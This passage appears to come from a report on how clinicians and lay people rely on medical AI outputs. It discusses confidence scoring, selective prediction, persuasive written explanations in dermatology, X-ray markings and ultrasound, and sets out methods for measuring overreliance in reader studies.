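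For each of the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0, a model must rate its confidence from 0 to 4, and it may answer "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the gap in scores came from how confidently the models gave their wrong answers.

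Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases to a human, so a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a different model from one that wanted the AI to withhold its answer at the right moments. Open-weight and specialised medical models attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often. Newer models have come out since, and their confidence needs to be tested in the same way.

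If a right answer on such a test earns *c* points and a wrong one loses *c*, a model that is right with probability *p* scores *c* × (2*p* − 1) on average. Answering therefore scores better than staying silent only when *p* is above 50%. But above 50%, if gains and losses match at every level of the scale, the highest confidence earns the most on average, even for a model that is right only 60% of the time. The test rewards a model for withholding answers that are probably wrong, but a good score does not show that a clinician can trust an answer given with a confidence of 4. A hospital would still need a table like the one above.

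### When the AI abstains

If a confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, the software can use it to decide which outputs to show without the clinician's input. In *selective prediction*, the tool hides outputs that seem likely to mislead and tells the clinician to decide alone. Developers have mostly evaluated this with simulations that combine clinicians' unaided answers for the withheld cases with their AI-assisted answers for the rest. They therefore assume that clinicians behave the same when the AI withholds its output as when they have no AI.

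Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. The cases were real patients with acute respiratory failure, as in Jabbour's earlier experiment with biased models. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or none. Clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, respectively).

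Every clinician began with three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that for some conditions the screen showed the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, this group had to tick a box confirming that the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

The figures below cover only the conditions on which the AI's output was a candidate for withholding.

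| | No AI | Outputs shown | Outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong outputs lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those outputs recovered 5. The remaining 7-point gap from working without AI was not significant, but the change in the kind of error was. Withholding returned unneeded treatments to their earlier level, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients.

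One likely explanation is that clinicians took "the model defers to you" to mean "the model found no disease". Suppose the screen for the man with the cough gives heart failure a score of 70, lung disease a score of 15, and for pneumonia shows only the message. The physician may read the missing score as a negative result, because users of most software learn that a blank means there is nothing to report, as with the unmarked areas of a mammogram. The visible score for heart failure may also bring that diagnosis to mind more easily, which would make pneumonia seem less likely. Either way, the physician could send him home with diuretics and no antibiotics.

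The experiment did not test these explanations, and it had no group that worked without AI throughout. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later misses, but it is hard to see why tiredness would increase missed treatments and leave unneeded ones unchanged. Among clinicians who had not used decision-support software before, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used it, the share was only 2 points higher. The experienced group may have understood the message better, but they were also older and more often physicians, so the comparison is only suggestive.

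A real tool would choose what to withhold less accurately than Jabbour and colleagues did, because they looked up the true diagnoses, which no hospital can do for a new patient. They hid wrong outputs and a few correct ones, so that 11% of the hidden outputs were right. In the Hanoi test of a chest X-ray network, described in an earlier section, 57 of every 100 flagged findings were wrong. Hiding the 50 that exceeded the threshold by the least, for example, would remove 36 wrong flags and 14 right ones, and the clinician would still see the other 21 wrong flags. Clinicians using such a filter would see misleading outputs for some conditions, and for others the absence of an output would be misleading.

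Selective prediction also assumes that clinicians keep their unaided skill. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the AI caused the decline. If it did, clinicians who take over when the tool abstains may be less accurate than the unaided clinicians whose results went into the simulation.

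Requiring clinicians to give an answer for each withheld condition is not enough to prevent the misses, since the form in this experiment already did so. Withholding all of the output may work better. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong outputs. If the whole panel were hidden, the man's physician would not see a score for heart failure beside a blank for pneumonia, but would also lose the scores that were right.

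If the tool has to hide its result for a single condition, the message can at least rule out the wrong reading: "No result for pneumonia. This does not make pneumonia less likely. Assess it from the film." Nobody has shown that such a message works, and clinicians in the experiment had already read much the same thing in a tick-box. But they read it once, before the first AI case, and beside the patient they saw "defers to you". A hospital could test the longer message cheaply by counting the treatments clinicians miss with each version on the same set of past patients.

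## Fitting the display to non-specialists and patients

Suppose the hospital posts the report on the man with the cough to an online portal. He reads that an opacity at the base of his right lung hides the edge of his diaphragm. He can open the X-ray, but he doesn't know where that edge should be or how sharp it normally looks. A radiologist can use this description to check the AI's answer, but the patient can only take it as another reason to believe the answer.

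To check the AI's reason for a diagnosis, the user has to recognise the sign in the image and know how well it separates the suggested disease from others. Specialists can usually do both for their own kind of image. Doctors outside the specialty know the diseases and the patient but may not recognise the sign. Trainees have learned the sign from typical examples but have seen few of the harmless findings that resemble it. A nurse may know that the patient moved during the scan, which the radiologist can only guess, but may never have learned to read the result. Patients know how their symptoms have changed but can seldom make either check.

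Readers may be able to check that the evidence a program highlights is real but lack the training to judge what it means. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads children's medical notes, underlines sentences matching the criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis based on the number of matches. Anyone can confirm that an underlined sentence is in the notes, but it takes training to decide whether a child who seldom plays with others is autistic or shy. Among the 21 clinicians, those still in training got 69% of cases right when the program's suggestion was right and none when it was wrong. Those who had finished training got 56% right when the suggestion was right and 67% when it was wrong. The percentages are very rough because only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, although the contrast between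 the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

### How lay people used four displays

The largest comparison of displays across levels of expertise is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, for which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026.

The lay participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border or several colours. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. The researchers assigned each person to one of four displays: the AI's prediction with a confidence figure, or the same prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or a written explanation.

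A separate image model had made every diagnosis. The researchers sent each photograph and its diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, and prompted it to give short reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones.

| Display | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
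|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays fall in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if people were simply following the AI more often. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department about the published version, rounds the effects of written explanations to 13% and 21%.

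The difference between written explanations and the bare prediction was not significant for right answers alone (p = 0.18) or for wrong answers alone (p = 0.11). But the two differences were in opposite directions, and the contrast between them was significant (p = 0.032). Together, the results are therefore stronger evidence that explanations increased deference than either result alone.

One photograph shows why the explanations were hard to resist. It showed a harmless mole of an irregular type, which the image model had labelled as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the statement that one half of the mole did not match the other. A participant would have seen that this was true, but did not know that some harmless moles are lopsided too. The statement was easy to verify by Fok and Weld's standard, but checking it did not establish whether the diagnosis was correct.

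Better-written explanations would not solve this. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was rated good, accuracy fell 12 points more for people given text than for people given a heatmap. Poor explanations were also persuasive, since text raised accuracy about 11 points more than a heatmap did when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that text made them more confident in their wrong answers.

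### Why the better average can be less safe

Written explanations gave lay people the highest average accuracy, and for nearly any tool worth using they would continue to do so. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Compared with the bare prediction, an explanation adds 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and costs 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. The two displays break even when

4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 58%

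At that accuracy, lay people would do better without any AI. The bare prediction helps them only when the AI is right more than 63% of the time, and the explanation only when it is right more than 61%. A developer who compared averages would therefore choose the explanation for any tool that helps at all. These estimates assume that people would respond to a weaker AI as they did to this one, but they might well trust it less.

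In 1,000 judgements with an AI that is right 83.3% of the time, as in the experiment, the explanation would produce about 40 more right answers than the bare prediction on the 833 cases the AI gets right, and about 11 more wrong answers on the other 167. The net benefit depends on which answers change. In the worst case, all 40 are harmless moles that people no longer mistake for melanoma, and all 11 are melanomas that they now take for harmless moles. The explanation would then do net harm if one missed melanoma mattered more than about four false alarms, and most people would say it matters far more.

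The experiment doesn't show how close real use would come to the worst case, but one result points in that direction. Nearly all of the AI's benefit to lay people was reassurance about harmless moles. With AI, they recognised 11.1 percentage points more of the harmless moles but only 0.5 points more of the melanomas, and the melanoma difference could easily be chance.

A tool that is accurate overall can also fail almost every time on a particular disease. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes an Indian evaluation of Aysa, a skin app for consumers. The app's top three suggestions included the right condition 86.1% of the time across 12 groups of skin disease, but its reported sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%. If people responded to such an app as Xu and colleagues' participants did, the prediction alone would lower their accuracy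 on those tumours by about 12 points, and a written explanation would lower it by about 18. Developers should therefore work out the break-even point separately for each disease that is dangerous for a patient to miss.

### Whether the doctors resisted wrong advice

The primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions without any patient history and typed in up to three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the AI was right about 80% of the time. Wrong advice changed the doctors' accuracy by no more than 2.1 points with any display, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise.

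The doctors' accuracy could not fall far, because their first diagnosis, made before they saw the AI's, was right in only 11.5% of cases. Each doctor saw two or three wrong suggestions, or about 380 across the group. If the doctors were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they began with about 44 right answers, or 11 for each display. Lay people lost about 30% of their initial accuracy when wrong advice came with a written explanation. The same proportional loss among the doctors would have been 3.5 points, which would have been very hard to distinguish from zero with so few right answers. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, although that is deference too.

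The cases in which the AI was right are more revealing, because the doctors had much to gain from its advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so the doctors must not have listed its correct answer first in more than half of the cases it got right. They often included it further down, and the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 16% to about 60%. This looks more like general caution about the AI than skill at telling its good advice from its bad. The format made caution easy, because doctors could add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own diagnosis.

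Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from task difficulty by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed a larger share of students than doctors as deferential, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

That classification is flawed because it counts as deferential anyone who was wrong on every case the AI got wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such cases 78% of the time, and so be classified as deferential. A lay person who ignored it and was right 70% of the time on the easier task would be misclassified this way only 9% of the time. Some of the extra deference among students may therefore be lack of skill. The flaw also weakens the study's conclusion that the people most in need of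 help are the most easily misled, because weak performers are more likely to meet the definition whatever they do with the advice.

Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's output before giving any answer. As the last section mentioned, they did worse on the AI's errors than those who answered first, although final accuracy over all cases was about the same. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. With about 19 doctors in each of the eight groups, that is a difference of roughly four people. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the doctors' resistance, and it at least suggests that the resistance depended on having their own answer to defend.

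### Why written reasons helped radiologists more

The doctors gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. The difference was not significant, so it is too early to conclude that explanations reduce the gain for primary care doctors. But the radiologists in an earlier section showed the opposite pattern, doing better with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than with its diagnosis alone.

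The most likely reason is that the radiologists' step-by-step output also contained more correct diagnoses. Xu and colleagues kept the diagnosis the same across all four displays, so the text could help only by improving how the doctors used that diagnosis. GPT-4V's short bullet points also supported one diagnosis and did not help doctors compare it with another.

Expertise may matter too, since the radiologists were working in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013), although 20 of them did worse. However, in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors made similar gains when predicting whether treatment would control a patient's disease. Both groups identified more of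 the patients whose disease it would control. That experiment compared explained predictions with no AI at all, so the predictions alone may have produced the gains.

Written explanations did have one clear benefit for the primary care doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI, even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can refer the patient, as many skin conditions seen in primary care require.

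### Marked X-rays for doctors who are not radiologists

Emergency and internal medicine doctors often have to read chest X-rays at night, when no radiologist is available. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested whether arrows on the X-ray help them. In the study, 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors and 106 radiologists each read eight X-rays, six of which counted in the analysis. Every X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, supposedly from an AI or an experienced radiologist, and half also had arrows.

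The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4 (p = 0.12). Non-radiologists reached 86.8% with arrows and advice labelled as an AI's, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached without arrows when the advice was labelled as a colleague's. This would be valuable for a hospital with no radiologist on duty.

All the advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was correct, so their accuracy scores measured only how often doctors agreed with good advice. In an earlier experiment with the same films, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that the doctors in their experiment would have failed too. The ChestAId experiment is consistent with this expectation, since boxes helped its non-radiologists only when the advice was right and came with high stated confidence.

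A hospital can't tell from its average accuracy whether arrows make readers less accurate when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of films and arrows raise accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on those, they could lower it by up to 51 points on the other 10% before the average fell.

### When the user has to make the image

In all of these experiments, somebody else had already produced a usable image. With ultrasound, the person holding the probe chooses which images the AI analyses. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, asked 20 people in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. Eight of the 20 were final-year medical students, three were first-year ear, nose and throat trainees and nine were senior trainees.

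Each operator found the nodule, graded it on a standard scale and froze the best frame. A program called S-Detect then measured the nodule, listed its features and displayed "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". The operator could then revise the grade, which determines whether the patient needs a biopsy.

The operators made the right biopsy decision 69.8% of the time before seeing the output and 69.3% afterwards. They changed 11 of 90 decisions, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Students made seven of the 11 changes.

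S-Detect was right on 40% to 100% of the nodules, depending on who held the probe. Its average accuracy was 71.3%, but a program that called every nodule benign would have scored 80%, because four of the five were benign. For the one patient who had cancer, S-Detect was right in only 15% of the scans.

The same program had performed much better on stored images. In *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, its specificity was 78.4%, compared with 52.9% for junior doctors, and its sensitivity was slightly higher than theirs. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, take the Copenhagen trial as evidence that interpreting selected images is a different task from acquiring them. Five patients are too few to estimate how S-Detect performs in general, and it might have identified a different cancer easily.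 The variation between operators is harder to dismiss because they all scanned the same people.

The S-Detect program was right 74% of the time when students did the scanning and 72% when senior trainees did, although two experts rated the seniors' scanning far higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 2.6 for the students. The experts were apparently not marking the qualities that made a frame good for the software.

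### Choosing a display for each user

| User | What this user can usually check | A reasonable starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | The sign, and what else could cause it | Diagnosis with features to inspect | Small gain for dermatologists over plain AI |
| Doctor outside the specialty | Whether the diagnosis fits the patient | Own answer first, then a brief prediction and an easy way to refer | Bare prediction did best in primary care, but not significantly |
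| Trainee | Typical examples of the sign | Own answer first, and a supervisor for changed answers | More deference among students, very small samples elsewhere |
| Nurse or other operator | How the image came about | A check of the image before any result | Wide variation between operators, but no test of such a check |
| Patient | Symptoms and changes over time | Advice on whom to see and how soon | No direct comparison with a diagnosis |

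The row for nurses rests on the least evidence, since neither Xu and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues nor Edström and colleagues included any.

One reason to give patients referral advice is that people can name a disease without knowing what to do about it. Lutton (2026) reports on a randomised study in JAMA Dermatology in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right 7.9% of the time with a web search and 22.8% with an AI prototype, but the AI did not improve their understanding of the next steps. Digital Health Insights cites a poll in which one in three people used AI chatbots for health advice, so many patients may already be getting possible diagnoses from AI without understanding what to do next.

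The right advice can also differ from the most likely diagnosis. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, a person should see a doctor whenever the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. At a chance of 5%, the display should give the diagnosis as "probably a harmless mole" and the advice as "have this looked at". A patient can't check either message. If the advice is needlessly cautious, a doctor will soon discover it, but nobody will discover a false reassurance until the mole changes.

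Lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment benefited from AI almost entirely by recognising harmless moles. A cautious tool that sends most of them to a doctor loses much of that benefit and increases demand for appointments. In the Columbia DBMI article, Xu suggests a compromise: the tool could help patients arrive with what they noticed, what remains uncertain and the questions they want to ask. Nobody has yet shown that patients given such a summary reach the right care sooner.

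The best evidence concerns persuasive wording. For lay users, replacing the written explanation with the bare prediction would have avoided about 11 wrong answers per 1,000 on the AI's errors, but lost about 40 right ones elsewhere. Xu and colleagues recommend showing the public similar images because they invite comparison. If safety comes first, however, their figures favour the bare prediction: when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 17.0 points with similar images and 14.6 with the prediction alone. They also propose showing uncertainty case by case, and Xu wants health AI to tell people plainly when they "should not rely heavily on this answer", but the experiment did not test either warning.

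*Image-quality checks* have a clear rationale, but no trial has tested them. Li and Wang propose that software test each image before analysing it, withhold a result if the image is unsuitable, and offer a route to expert review. In a simple version, the operator would freeze three frames, and the software would show a result only if it gave the same answer for all three. This would catch the unstable results but not consistent errors. For the Copenhagen patient who had cancer, if each frame had an independent 15% chance of the right answer, all three would be wrong 61% of the time, and the software would show the wrong answer. Frames from a single operator tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be higher.

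A *route to a specialist* needs a rule for when to use it. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when the AI's suggestion substantially alters the user's first assessment. In the Copenhagen trial, a rule that covered every changed decision would have sent 11 of 90 decisions to an expert, who could have reversed the seven bad changes and kept the four good ones. The software has to record the operator's first answer for this to work. The rule would not help patients whose operator was wrong from the start and did not change the decision.

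## Testing whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

A hospital that has chosen a display still doesn't know whether its clinicians will notice when the tool is wrong. Published experiments give only a rough idea, because they used different tools and participants and often lacked an essential comparison. The hospital can learn more by running a reader study before the tool goes live and monitoring decisions afterwards.

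### Designing the reader study

Clinicians should read films under three conditions: without AI, with the bare verdict, and with the verdict plus the display. Without unaided readings, the study can't show whether the AI does harm, which was a gap in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Without a verdict-only condition, the display may get credit for an effect of the verdict. The procedure has five steps:

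1. Collect films of past patients with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, follow-up or experts who never saw the AI's output.
2. Run the tool on all of them and choose a set that includes many of its real errors, both missed findings and false alarms.
3. Have each clinician read in all three conditions, in random order, with several weeks between sessions if the films repeat.
4. Record an unaided answer for every film as well as the final one, with the location of the finding, the clinician's confidence and the reading time.
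5. Score the films that the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

If twenty clinicians each read ten films that the AI got wrong, they provide 200 readings for each display. The difference between two displays then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, or more if the clinicians differ greatly from one another. Halving the margin takes four times as many readings, but recruitment often limits how many a study can collect. *Do as AI say* (2021) used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish.

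If clinicians will see the AI's output immediately in practice, they should see it immediately in the study, and their unaided answers should come from a separate session. Asking for an answer just before showing the output is the easiest way to get an unaided answer, but the study then tests the clinician-first workflow, which reduces deference to the AI.

A study should count a clinician's answer as correct only if it gives the correct finding in the correct place. Suppose a film shows a tumour in the left lung, but the AI outlines a harmless scar in the right lung. If a radiologist accepts the outline and reports a suspected tumour, a study that records only "tumour" or "no tumour" would count the answer as correct, even though the patient would then have a biopsy of the scar.

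### Keeping AI out of the reference standard

AI output can also anchor the experts who set the reference standard. Suppose a tool misreads 100 of 1,000 films, and the experts see its output and accept 20 of those errors as correct. The tool's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and a clinician who rightly overrules it on those 20 films is scored as wrong.

A subtler problem can arise when evaluators score clinicians against labels from the same source that developers used to train the model. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examined this with 51 Hungarian school students, who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without AI, 28 days apart. The X-rays came from the public collection whose labels the AI was trained on. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's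 output, and placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic.

| Reference standard | X-rays scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| New panel | 27 that it considered clear | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful X-rays. Under the public labels, seeing the AI's output raised the students' accuracy by 7.7 points on these and by 2.5 points on the other 27. On the doubtful X-rays, the AI steered students towards the labelling conventions it had learned, and scoring against the public labels counted this as improvement.

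The experiment does not prove that AI had corrupted the labels. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the model and the labels were biased towards the same errors. The new panel's labels may be no more accurate than the public ones, since its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grades. Leaving out the doubtful X-rays also explains more of the change than relabelling does, because on the 27 clear ones the benefit was not significant under the public labels either (p = 0.087). But the benefit was also not significant when the researchers kept all 50 X-rays and counted the doubtful ones all as healthy or all as arthritic.

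The choice of standard also changed which students seemed careless. On two X-rays, the public label and the AI both indicated a healthy knee, while the panel saw arthritis. Students agreed with the AI in 51 readings of these X-rays, which counted as sensible reliance under the public labels but as overreliance under the panel's. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor who set the reference standard, what information they could see, and for separate results on doubtful cases.

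### Counting changed answers

Average accuracy can't distinguish a clinician who checks the AI from one who copies it, but four counts can:

| Measure | What to count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-wrong changes | Right unaided answers that became wrong after wrong advice | Readings with a right unaided answer and wrong advice |
| Wrong-to-right changes | Wrong unaided answers that became right after right advice | Readings with a wrong unaided answer and right advice |
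| Overreliance rate | Final answers that followed wrong advice | Readings with wrong advice |
| Underreliance rate | Final answers that rejected right advice | Readings with right advice |

The last column matters because published rates often use a different denominator. Baltay and colleagues report overreliance in 15.6% of all readings under the public labels. The AI was wrong in 30% of readings, so the students followed it in about half of the readings it got wrong. If the tool had been wrong on only 5% of films, the same behaviour would have given a seemingly reassuring figure of 2.6%.

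The overreliance rate includes mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. If a radiologist misses a faint nodule unaided and misses it again when the AI leaves it unmarked, the second miss counts as overreliance even though the AI may not have influenced it. Counting only right-to-wrong changes, where the clinician was right unaided but wrong after seeing the AI's output, excludes such cases.

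Reading time is most informative when reported separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Clinicians usually slow down when they notice something wrong, so similar times on right and wrong advice, as with ChestAId's boxes, suggest that they didn't notice the errors. Confidence should also be separated by correctness. If a display raises average confidence from 70% to 85% on both right and wrong answers, clinicians have become more confident but no better at telling which of their answers to doubt.

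### From raw counts to a choice

In a hypothetical study, ten radiologists read the same 80 films in each of the three conditions. The set contains 20 films of each kind in the table below, so each cell shows the number of correct final answers out of 200.

| Film | No AI | Verdict only | Marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, and the AI finds it | 160 | 180 | 180 |
| Disease, and the AI misses it | 120 | 100 | 50 |
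| Healthy, and the AI clears it | 170 | 180 | 180 |
| Healthy, and the AI flags it | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Raw accuracy | 75% | 70% | 70% |

The marked region makes false alarms easier to dismiss and missed diseases harder to find. The overall rates don't show this difference, because both displays have an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of 10%. On these figures, the AI does harm and the two displays are equally bad. Suppose that, on the films where the AI missed the disease, 74 of the 120 right unaided answers became wrong with the marked region, and 4 wrong ones became right. The right-to-wrong rate on those films is 62%.

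The raw accuracy is misleading because the AI was wrong on half of the films, far more than in practice. Suppose that in this hospital 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The tool finds 90 of them and misses 10, and it clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients and flags 90. The hospital multiplies each number by the share of such films that radiologists got wrong, which extends the joint-accuracy formula from the first section to two kinds of error. For the marked region:

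missed diseases = 90 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.75 = 16.5

false alarms = 810 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.25 = 103.5

| Per 1,000 patients | No AI | Verdict only | Marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diseases | 22 | 14 | 16.5 |
| False alarms | 144 | 126 | 103.5 |
| Accuracy | 83.4% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Total cost, if a missed disease is as bad as 20 false alarms | 584 | 406 | 433.5 |

With realistic numbers of patients, both displays are more accurate than unaided reading, and the marked region is the most accurate. But the bare verdict is better once the hospital weighs the harm from each kind of error. Compared with the bare verdict, the marked region prevents 22.5 false alarms but adds 2.5 missed diseases, so it is the better choice only if a missed disease is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital should agree on that ratio with clinicians and patients before anyone sees the results.

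However, this study is too small to show whether marking the region leads radiologists to miss more diseases or fewer. The AI finds 90 of the 100 diseases, so a small error in measuring how radiologists read the films showing those 90 greatly changes the estimated total. If every reading is treated as independent, the true effect of marking the region could be anywhere from about 3 fewer missed diseases to 8 more. A study with many AI errors measures overreliance well, but measuring the overall effect also requires many films that the AI reads correctly.

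Reweighting also assumes that radiologists behave the same at any error rate. Radiologists who see a tool fail on every other film will probably become suspicious of it, so those using a better tool may well follow its rare errors more often than the study suggests.

### Measuring the pull of advice on pathologists

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for measuring these effects. In the study, 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing, a common method, needs at least 25% tumour cells.

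Each participant judged 20 images without AI and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working cell detector, and the experiment used the errors it actually made. It was trained on one of the three image collections in the experiment. Its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

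The average error in participants' estimates fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But their decisions at the 25% cut-off did not improve in the same way. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, a participant moved to the AI's side of the cut-off. The move corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and overturned a right answer in 38, which is about 7% of all readings with AI. The share would be higher among readings in which the participant was right without AI and the AI was wrong, since only those could go from right to wrong in this way.

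The AI may not have caused some of the 38. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

Because the answers were percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could also measure partial influence. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

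A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On a similar scale, the participants gave advice an average weight of 0.51, or about half. That can be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. It matters more whether people give bad advice less weight. The participants did, but bad advice still moved their estimates towards it.

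Time pressure raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Overturned answers were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings each. The errors in those readings were larger under pressure (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), but with so few readings the difference could easily be chance. A countdown also differs from a long reading list at the end of a shift, so a hospital that wants to know how fatigue affects checking could schedule some of its study sessions then.

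### Scrambling the explanation

An explanation may reassure clinicians whatever it contains, so tests of explanations need a control similar to the placebo in a drug trial. The evaluator keeps the AI's advice the same but scrambles the reasons given for it, without telling the clinicians.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians catch errors from a system that recommends insulin doses. The system lists the factors behind each dose, such as recent blood sugar readings, and how much each one raised or lowered it. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled these amounts among the factors, and experts checked that the scrambled lists made no medical sense. Eight clinicians chose doses with the AI's recommendation and the scrambled list in front of them.

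The explanations helped less and in some cases did harm, especially among the four junior clinicians. Clinicians were therefore using the explanations, since they would have done equally well with either list if they had ignored them. But the benefit score combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so it is unclear whether the juniors chose worse doses or became less sure of good ones. A loss of confidence would at least suggest that they had noticed something odd.

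A fuller test would scramble the reasons for wrong advice as well as right advice, and report how often clinicians followed each.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Clinicians follow advice equally often with real and scrambled reasons | They are not using the content |
| Scrambled reasons make them reject right and wrong advice alike | They read the reasons and judge the tool by them |
| Real reasons make them reject more wrong advice, but no more right advice | The content helps them check |

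The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning came closest to the first row, since wrong reasoning did not put them off its right diagnoses.

### Why ratings of trust and usefulness are not enough

Questionnaires that ask clinicians to rate a display are much cheaper than reader studies, and vendors often quote the results. But clinicians who have followed a wrong output usually don't know that it was wrong, so the mistake can't lower their rating. They may also like a display for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Most of the radiologists in the study by Tang and colleagues preferred a display that had not improved their performance.

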